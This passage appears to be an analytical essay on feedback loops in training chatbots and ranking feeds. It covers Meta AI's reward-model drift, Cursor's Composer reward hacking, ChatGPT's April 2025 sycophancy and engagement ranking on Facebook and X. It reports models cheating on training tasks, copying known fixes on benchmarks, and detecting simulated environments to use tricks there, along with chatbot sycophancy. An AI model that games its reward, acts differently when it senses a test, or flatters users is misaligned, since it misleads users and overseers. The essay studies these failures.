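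Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the public launch raised both measures. The largest gains in a single test were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Version 12 was the exception:

| | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Version 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| Version 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| Version 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |

Before release, version 12 had looked like the best of them because, on conversations from real users, the reward model preferred its replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time. Successful versions usually managed 50% to 65%. On conversations from Meta's internal testers, however, the reward model preferred version 12's replies only 43.7% of the time, making it worse than its predecessor by that measure. A real improvement would probably have shown up in both sets of conversations. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards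 replies that the reward model had little basis for judging.

Their figures on the reward model make this plausible. A reward model trained on comparisons up to mid-November 2024 agreed with annotators on 62.8% of that month's live chats. On the batch from late December it agreed on only 54.6%, so it had lost nearly two-thirds of its advantage over guessing in about six weeks. Retraining with the new batch raised agreement to 66.9%. A reward model can therefore become unreliable quickly in a product like this, and a chatbot that trains hard against it is optimizing for an outdated signal.

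After version 12, the team adopted a rule that a new version should beat the old one no more than 65% of the time according to the reward model, and ideally about 60%. The team also treats a gap between the two sets of conversations as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 followed the rule, and engagement rose again. That is encouraging, but the threshold is based on one failure and a few successes, and the team changed its data and annotation guidelines in the same period. The rule also compares each version only with the one before, so a chatbot could drift a long way over several versions even if each beat the last only 60% of the time.

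Emoji use shows how hard it can be to trace a chatbot's habit to its source. It jumped in versions 11 and 12, and the team suspected that overuse contributed to version 12's failure, although version 11 had one of the best results. In a separate experiment, the team removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so adding emojis couldn't increase the reward. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot was imitating its own earlier messages in the conversation, and training amplified the habit. The team now cleans up the conversations it trains on as well as the reward.

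Nie and colleagues had also built reward models from user behaviour, such as whether people kept chatting or gave a thumbs-up. The models' scores agreed fairly well with the annotators' judgements, but the team decided not to optimise for them directly because it found four biases that a chatbot could exploit.

Delayed ratings taught the reward model to prefer long answers over clarifying questions, because users often left the question unrated and then gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed. Users also gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the messages were full of thanks and good wishes. This ending bias had caused the goodbyes in Meta AI, and Nie and colleagues link it to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

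The ratio of positive to negative ratings also varied a lot between uses, such as romantic role play and image generation, so a reward model could score well by recognising the type of conversation without judging the reply. The model gave too much weight to how happy the user had seemed in earlier messages. A cheerful user may well give a thumbs-up to a mediocre reply.

The team therefore used the predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only to help rank candidate replies when choosing training examples. This puts less optimization pressure on those predictions, because the chatbot learns from replies that also satisfied the annotator-based reward.

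The three rewards affected clarifying questions differently. Training on hearts roughly halved follow-up questions, thumbs ratings would have discouraged clarifying questions in the character chatbots, and Composer's reward led it to ask too many. Whether a question helps depends on whether the request was unclear, which none of these rewards measured.

Meta caught version 12 because engagement fell in an A/B test. But a version that raised engagement by making people feel they couldn't leave would have looked like a success in the same test.

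### Do real users expose cheating sooner?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more ways to cheat but makes cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulator gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. Real users are trying to get something done, so they object when the model cheats, and each attempted hack becomes "a bug report" that the team can use to repair the training.

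Cursor's later work supports part of this. Many simulator cheats work only because the simulator is artificial. For some of Composer 2.5's training tasks, Cursor deleted a feature from a codebase and asked the model to write it again. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model once found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what a deleted function had looked like. Another time, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Live training removes that opportunity, because when a customer wants a new feature, there is no deleted version to recover.

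Models may also behave differently when they can tell that a task is fake. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model sometimes detects a simulated environment and tries tricks there that it doesn't use in production.

Developers can detect some cheats in a simulator. Cursor found the cache and Java tricks with automated monitoring tools. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain built an AI auditor to read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a test made from real bugs that programmers have since fixed. The auditor flagged 63% of the successful attempts as cases where the model had looked up the known fix, mostly on the public web. When Jain's team blocked access to the internet and the project's history, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's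 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Real users wouldn't have exposed this copying, because someone with a bug that another person has already fixed would be glad to get the same fix. Copying is a fault only if the aim is to measure whether the model can solve the problem itself.

The production cases don't show users reporting the problems either. Cursor noticed the excess clarifying questions through monitoring. Its account of the broken tool calls doesn't mention complaints, and the pipeline was discarding the sessions in which users had the most to complain about. At Meta, hearts increased as the needless goodbyes spread. Users who found the goodbyes irritating could withhold a heart, but 99.9% of messages get no heart anyway, so the data didn't distinguish irritated users from others who gave no heart.

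So Cursor's argument holds when users can see the fault and the reward records their reaction. Coding meets both conditions fairly often, since users tend to delete failed code or send an annoyed message, and Composer's reward can include these reactions. But nobody has published a comparison of how long the same cheat lasts in a simulator and in live use, so the claim that cheats are caught sooner in live use remains a plausible guess.

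Live training also exposes users to the model's failed attempts. In the same interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied some of Composer's training infrastructure, points out that a bad attempt in a simulator wastes only some computing time, whereas in live use it affects a customer. AI Engineer (2026) describes a way to combine simulation with live feedback. An outer loop uses user feedback and A/B tests to identify which behaviours matter, and the results shape the tasks and rewards of an inner loop, where the model is trained. Users' reactions then influence the reward only indirectly, although a bias in what users report could still affect the tasks.

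Live feedback is much less useful when the fault is hidden. Jackson and colleagues themselves describe a model that splits code into needlessly small functions to satisfy a complexity metric. The program runs, so the user may accept it without noticing the problem. Users may also miss a security hole, or believe an assistant that reports a booking it never made. The system records the reward while the user is still satisfied. If the user discovers the fault a month later, training may already have run through a hundred more cycles.

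## Why did ChatGPT turn sycophantic in April 2025?

*Sycophancy* means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or their interests. Users rarely report flattery as a fault, because they often enjoy it. ChatGPT was already somewhat sycophantic in early 2025, and an April update to its default model, GPT-4o, made the problem much worse. The feedback loop behind these updates was slow, but the failure still reached many people because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI.

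### From launch to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints followed almost at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in To Vima, reports that when another user asked whether they were one of the smartest, kindest and most moral people ever to live, ChatGPT answered that they might be closer to that than they realised.

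OpenAI watched early usage for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects quickly. On Monday 28 April it began moving everyone back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The late-March version that OpenAI rolled back to was also sycophantic, so the rollback could remove only the sycophancy added since then. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained publicly that the last couple of updates were too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

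### How the reward shifted

The April update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs ratings, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but a made-up example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose the total reward is

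$$R = w\,R_{\text{main}} + (1-w)\,R_{\text{user}}$$

For example, a user shares a weak business plan. The main reward scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the user-feedback reward scores the flattering reply 3 points higher. If the main reward has weight $w$ and the user-feedback reward has weight $1-w$, the candid reply's overall lead is $w - 3(1-w) = 4w - 3$, so it wins only if $w$ is above 0.75. If one change lowers $w$ from 0.85 to 0.79, the candid reply still wins, so testing that change alone would not reveal a problem. A second change of the same size lowers $w$ to 0.73, and the flattering reply wins.

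With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, a model that began with no preference between the two replies would end up writing the candid reply about 55 times as often as the flattering one at the first weight and 5 times as often at the second. At the third weight, it would write the flattering reply about twice as often as the candid one.

It's unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift toward sycophancy, and that memory made it worse in some cases but not, as far as it could tell, in general. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more firmly that the teams that examined the update found that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. Retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, would settle the question, but OpenAI hasn't published such a test.

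OpenAI had also been training GPT-4o on user preferences before April. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes a method known inside the company as "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces the report at length.

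Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on tests of science and reasoning. They did far better than expected on the site LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), and one person who worked on the model said that daily use of ChatGPT got a "'wow' bump". Some staff warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe. The April update therefore looks more like a further step in an approach that had been succeeding with users than a new mistake.

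### Why the review let it through

OpenAI put the update through its usual checks before release:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Among the highest-scoring candidates |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model feels to talk to | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
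| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices, usage | Users preferred it and returned more often |
| Sycophancy test | – | None existed |

The A/B test was a poor check for this failure because it measured roughly what the training had rewarded. If people tend to give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will flatter them and do well in a test that counts the same ratings. Falling engagement had revealed the problem with Meta's version 12, but at OpenAI engagement rose. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users of this version, known internally as HH, were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day.

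Accounts differ on what staff who had talked to the model said about it. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. In both accounts, OpenAI gave good metrics more weight than testers' unease and released the update.

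OpenAI could have tested the model for sycophancy. Anthropic, a rival developer, had built a suitable test in 2022, and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of its release process.

Test users had liked the model, but the public quickly objected to it. This may be partly because an A/B test collects reactions to one answer at a time. Users may well be pleased to hear that their idea is brilliant, but the compliment loses its value when they see ChatGPT praise the idea of a soggy cereal cafe. The complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and many others may have kept enjoying the praise.

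### What OpenAI promised and what followed

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including those of deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It would give some updates to volunteers first, in an "alpha" phase, and list known limitations when it announced updates. In its earlier statement, OpenAI had also promised to steer the model away from sycophancy through training and system prompts, and to offer a choice of personalities.

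OpenAI later said it had adjusted training to keep user ratings from having too much influence. It had not promised to stop training on them.

OpenAI later did some of the testing it had promised. Its *GPT-5 System Card*, from August 2025, reports significant advances in minimising sycophancy. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers an October update, describes work with more than 170 mental health experts and a new set of tests for emotional reliance. OpenAI says this work cut the responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. According to the *GPT-5.1* system card, the next release, GPT-5.1 Instant, did slightly worse than the October model on mental health and emotional reliance, though better than the August one. OpenAI disclosed the decline, as it had said it would, but released the model anyway.

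OpenAI also came under commercial pressure again. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, according to Schechner and colleagues, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". A spokeswoman said the company balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

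OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying subscribers within days after users complained that the new model was cold. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This figure understates the model's appeal, since people had to pay at least $20 a month to use it and select it again for every new chat. To Vima reports that officials gave another reason in internal meetings: they had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm.

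By then a judge had combined 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. OpenAI says it is still unclear how far chatbots cause such crises. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people in a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT, but these cases can't show how many of those people would have become ill anyway.

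Other users felt that GPT-4o had helped them. One man told the Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions, most of them to keep it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, describes people recreating it through OpenAI's developer service, where it remained available. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, finds that some people saw sycophancy as therapeutic, and argues against trying to eliminate it everywhere.

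This attachment poses a problem for OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Many of these people were satisfied with GPT-4o for months, so a satisfaction measure would count them as successes whether the model was helping them or encouraging a harmful dependence.

### Why people reward agreement

The thumbs ratings could have this effect only if people tend to rate agreement highly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a Stanford study published in Science. They first measured how often 11 models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, sided with users.

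On 3,027 requests for advice, human respondents endorsed what the person had done or planned 39% of the time, and the models' rate was on average 48 percentage points higher. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, which included putting a former supervisor's signature on a document.

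The study's main finding is that models affirm users 49% more often than people do. That number appears to be the average of those three figures, so the gap would be 49 percentage points. The rates leave out replies that took no clear side. The median model took a side on only 885 of the advice requests, so the models did not endorse almost everything they read.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute where others had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were, on seven-point scales, when the AI took their side.

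| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of coming back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People rated the agreeable replies about 9–15% higher in quality, and in the first and third experiments said they were 13% more likely to return. The April update had also done better on liking and returning in its A/B test. After the live chats, people who had talked to the agreeable model were less willing to repair the relationship, yet some participants praised such models as objective or honest.

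One of the experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. This made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Some of OpenAI's testers seem to have worried mainly about gushing language, but a team that fixes only the tone could leave most of the harm in place.

The experiments measured intentions after a single exchange, so they don't show whether people would have returned or apologised. The alternative to the agreeable reply was also always a disapproving one, so people may have been marking down criticism as much as rewarding agreement. A reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would push a model towards agreement in either case.

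### How agreement could build into delusion

The MIT-led paper *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) modelled what agreement might do over a longer conversation. Its users are simulated and update their beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule, so carelessness can't explain any delusion they develop.

A user starts out 50% sure of a true claim, such as that vaccines are safe. In each round she states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to how strongly she believes each side. The chatbot looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of favouring the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she just gave, making it up if necessary. She assumes the chatbot is impartial and updates her belief accordingly.

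Each report multiplies the odds of the side it supports by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. To become 99% sure of the false side, which means odds of 99 to 1, she must hear 12 more reports for it than against it, since $1.5^{11}$ is about 86 and $1.5^{12}$ is about 130. With an impartial chatbot, the chance that she ever becomes this sure is about $(0.4/0.6)^{12}$, or 0.8%. A sycophantic chatbot raises that chance because each report for the false side makes her more likely to voice that side next time, which brings another report supporting it.

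The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Even when the chatbot was sycophantic in only 10% of rounds, significantly more users became 99% sure of the falsehood than with an impartial chatbot. When it was sycophantic in every round, half of them did. Rijo (2026) put that last figure in the headline, *Always-sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*, but it follows directly from the set-up. An always-sycophantic chatbot supplies no independent evidence, so the user ends up believing whichever side she voiced first.

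Two remedies helped but didn't solve the problem. The first was to stop the chatbot from making things up. It could still choose which of its two facts to share, and at least one of them favours the false side $1 - 0.6^2 = 64\%$ of the time, compared with 40% for a fact picked at random. The second was to tell users that the chatbot might be sycophantic. They then learned to discount a chatbot that flattered them constantly, but one that flattered them in 10–50% of rounds still misled significantly more users than an impartial one. With both remedies in place, sycophancy still had a significant effect once it reached 20% of rounds. Users who knew about the risk were more easily misled by selected truths than by inventions, probably because selection is harder to detect.

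The model can't show how often this happens to real people, because its users get information only from the chatbot, while a real person can also ask a doctor or a friend. But it suggests that rewarding accuracy alongside approval may not be enough, since a chatbot can flatter someone without telling them anything false.

### Would removing the thumbs ratings have fixed it?

The new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably doesn't fully explain ChatGPT's sycophancy. The March version was sycophantic before OpenAI added that reward, so the reward wasn't necessary for the problem to appear. User feedback could still have contributed earlier, because GPT-4o had already learned from users' choices between pairs of answers.

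Chatbots were also sycophantic before ChatGPT's thumbs reward. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces the research back to Perez and colleagues, who found that larger language models more often repeated the answer a user seemed to prefer. Sharma and colleagues then studied five assistants for habits such as matching users' views and copying their mistakes. Developers had trained chatbots mainly on the judgements of paid annotators, who can also mistake agreement for quality. The Stanford participants did something close to annotators' work, since they were recruited to fill in rating scales.

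Besides having guidelines, annotators are partly protected from flattery because they usually judge replies to somebody else, whereas users rate replies that may praise their own plans. User ratings therefore seem likely to push a model harder towards flattery than annotators' ratings do. Meta's experiment with Love reactions also suggests this, but nobody has published a direct comparison on the same model.

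Other parts of training can also contribute. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in Nature that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic (cited in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, 2026). This is compatible with the Stanford result on tone, because the Stanford team changed the wording but kept the verdict the same, while training for warmth can change the verdict too.

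One way to separate these causes is to test a model after each stage of training, as *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) does. One of its tests counts how often a model abandons a correct answer as a user pushes back in four increasingly forceful steps, citing a source in the last. If a model already had this habit before any user feedback entered training, removing the thumbs ratings could not cure it.

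## What did engagement ranking do to social media feeds?

Tracing divisive posts to a feed's ranking is as hard as tracing a chatbot's flattery to its thumbs ratings. People insulted each other online before any algorithm ranked their posts, and they choose whom to follow. To find out what ranking adds, researchers have to compare a ranked feed with another feed the same people could have seen.

Most social media feeds work by prediction. For each post a user could see, the system estimates the chance of each kind of reaction, multiplies it by a weight, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top:

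$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\,P(\text{reaction } k)$$

Engagement ranking is a live feedback loop, like any click predictor that a company keeps retraining. It isn't always reinforcement learning, because staff may set the weights $w_k$ by hand.

### Facebook's points for comments and anger

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that its News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive reading and watching. He said this would be better for people's well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, describes a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

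Facebook called its new target "meaningful social interactions" and measured it in points. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5 points, and a significant comment or reshare was worth 30 points. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

The change worked by the company's own measures. In tests that August, time on the site had fallen as predicted, but the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. But in surveys that summer, many users felt that their feeds had got worse.

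Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that autumn that the most divisive posts were doing best. One, a list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. The formula could not distinguish arguments from friendly conversations, and if every comment counted as significant, the comments alone were worth 480,000 likes.

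Facebook's researchers similarly reported that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In 2019 they also confirmed that posts with many angry emojis were more likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news, according to the Washington Post investigation *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). Zuckerberg had once encouraged users to click the angry face on posts they disliked, which would have led Facebook to show them more of the same.

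I suspect the angry emoji, the best-known part of this story, was a small part of the formula. Users clicked it 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. At 5 points each, those clicks would have been worth about 3% as much as the likes. They counted for more on the posts that attracted them, but those posts probably attracted comments too, and a comment could be worth six times as much as an angry click.

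Facebook changed the weights by hand over several years:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Cut every emoji reaction from five likes to four |
| April 2019 | Began demoting posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions |
| Spring 2020 | Reduced the boost for civic and health posts that people further down a chain of reshares were likely to share or comment on |
| 2020 | Cut every emoji reaction to 1.5 likes |
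| September 2020 | Cut the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes |
| August 2021 | Announced wider tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts |

After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight in its ranking to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on the site didn't change. Facebook adjusted other signals at about the same time, so this change may not explain the whole improvement, but the company could evidently remove some of the harm without reducing activity.

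Other fixes met more resistance. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the reshare-chain change beyond civic and health posts. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", meaning a loss of meaningful social interactions, the metric that had helped cause the problem.

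Demotion also failed on posts with very high scores. Facebook could push a suspect post down by halving its score. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Those posts could stay at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

Facebook's own staff had said that a ranking change made the platform angrier. Andy Stone, Facebook's spokesman, told the Journal that the change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but it does not address the staff's narrower claim. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to answering them when he said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to track down and limit the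 damage.

### What ranking added on Twitter

Outside researchers can't rerun Facebook's internal tests, but they can collect what a platform shows its users. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this for Twitter (now X) in February 2023, when its ranking used predictions of ten kinds of engagement. They recruited 806 American users to install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, with the two feeds shuffled together. Since the same person judged both feeds, differences between users can't explain the results.

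The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
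| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Users said they slightly preferred the tweets in Twitter's ranked feed overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had shown that ranking made people spend more time on the site, so for political tweets, users' behaviour conflicted with their stated preferences.

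Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of about twenty collected. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's ranking. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side, which made the feed more one-sided. Users saw fewer attacks on their own side and about as many on their opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without this side effect. The researchers had few tweets to choose from, and half of those had been selected for engagement, so a platform could probably find more civil tweets from the other side.

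An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller social network that lets outsiders build feeds, suggests that the pattern isn't specific to Twitter. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 American election: a chronological feed, an engagement-ranked feed, or one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), the engagement-ranked feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. The third feed contained less outrage than the engagement-ranked one, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

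Replies may explain much of the amplification. Ziv Epstein and colleagues studied 715 X users in autumn 2024 (described in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). People mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values, but they often replied to content that clashed with them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet the ranking algorithm seemed to learn more from them than from more common reactions.

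Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely agreed. In August 2026 he said that the model predicting replies had been the biggest source of ragebait. X had since given the model's predictions fifteen times as much weight for posts from friends, which he said cut ragebait about tenfold. Outsiders haven't tested that claim. Facebook's 2018 formula also considered whether people were friends, so this kind of adjustment doesn't always prevent the problem.

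### Did the feeds change people's politics?

Showing people angrier posts doesn't necessarily make them angrier citizens. Meta and outside academics ran the largest experiments on this question on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Meta could reject study designs only on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds, and the academics had the final say over what they published, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

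*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for some Facebook and Instagram users. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. After three months, the researchers detected no change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

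Two related experiments on Facebook had similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports that cutting posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third did not measurably change any of eight attitudes. In the other experiment, removing reshared posts left polarisation unchanged and made people less well informed about the news, because more of the reshared news came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. This second result complicates the complaint that Facebook gave reshares too much weight.

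Later experiments on X changed the feed in more specific ways. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Science, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange people's feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. For a week, the extension moved flagged posts down for some people and added more for others. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees.

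*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own ranking instead. In 2023 the researchers paid people to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some had to switch and others kept the feed they already used, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off.

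*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest test, which used an extension for Facebook, Reddit and X to compare the platforms' normal feeds with five alternatives. These variously promoted constructive posts, demoted toxic ones or added reliable news.

| Change to the feed | People in the comparison | Length | Effect on feelings about the parties | Source |
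|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: ranked to chronological | 23,000 | 3 months | None detected | Guess and colleagues |
| Instagram: ranked to chronological | 21,000 | 3 months | None detected | Guess and colleagues |
| X: hostile posts moved down | 727 | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party | Piccardi and colleagues |
| X: hostile posts added | 529 | 7 days | 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party | Piccardi and colleagues |
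| X: algorithm turned on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | None detected | Gauthier and colleagues |
| X: algorithm turned off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | None detected | Gauthier and colleagues |
| Facebook, Reddit and X: five alternative rankings | 9,386 | 6 months | Gap between own and other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees | Stray and colleagues |

Turning X's algorithm on changed some political opinions. An index of views on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, people became 7.4 percentage points more likely to view Ukraine's president negatively. Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

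The null and positive results are compatible, partly because the experiments changed different things. A chronological feed removes some incivility but adds political and untrustworthy posts, and these effects might cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues altered only the posts they expected to polarise people, and reduced exposure to them by 91%. Tech Policy Press's *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that a chronological feed isn't a reasonable alternative to ranking, since people like its content less.

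The findings of Gauthier and colleagues suggest another reason. People who switched to X's algorithm began following more conservative activists, and those accounts would still appear in a chronological feed, so turning ranking off for three months can't undo years of its influence on whom people follow. Alternatively, people who had chosen the chronological feed may have been easier to influence. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar differences and got much the same result, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality.

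Timing may matter too. Facebook cut the weight of angry reactions to zero in September 2020, and the chronological-feed experiment began in October. The experiment therefore compared a chronological feed with a ranking that Facebook had already softened, so its results don't measure the effects of the 2018 formula.

The effects are also small enough for a study to miss. Stray and colleagues found that polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. A simple comparison of 23,000 people split evenly between two feeds would miss an effect of that size almost half the time. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would make detection more likely, but a study that detects no change could still have missed one this small.

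The positive results also need some caution. Adding a few hostile posts had about as much effect as removing nearly all of them, which is odd, though both estimates have wide margins of error. The researchers found changes in anger and sadness when they asked people in the middle of their feeds, but not in the survey afterwards. Six months of re-ranking had a statistically significant effect on polarisation (p < 0.05), but that was one of ten main outcomes, and there was no detectable effect on empathy or support for political violence.

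In the six-month experiment, people whose feeds were re-ranked spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.32 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the feeds that added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. Adding news gave one of the largest reductions in polarisation, so people may not most enjoy the feed that improves their view of their opponents.

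### How publishers and parties adapt

All of these experiments changed what people saw but not the supply of posts. Over a longer period, ranking can change that supply through a second feedback loop. Publishers and politicians watch which posts reach the most people and produce more like them. The ranking models then have more such posts to choose from and train on, even if their predictions were accurate all along.

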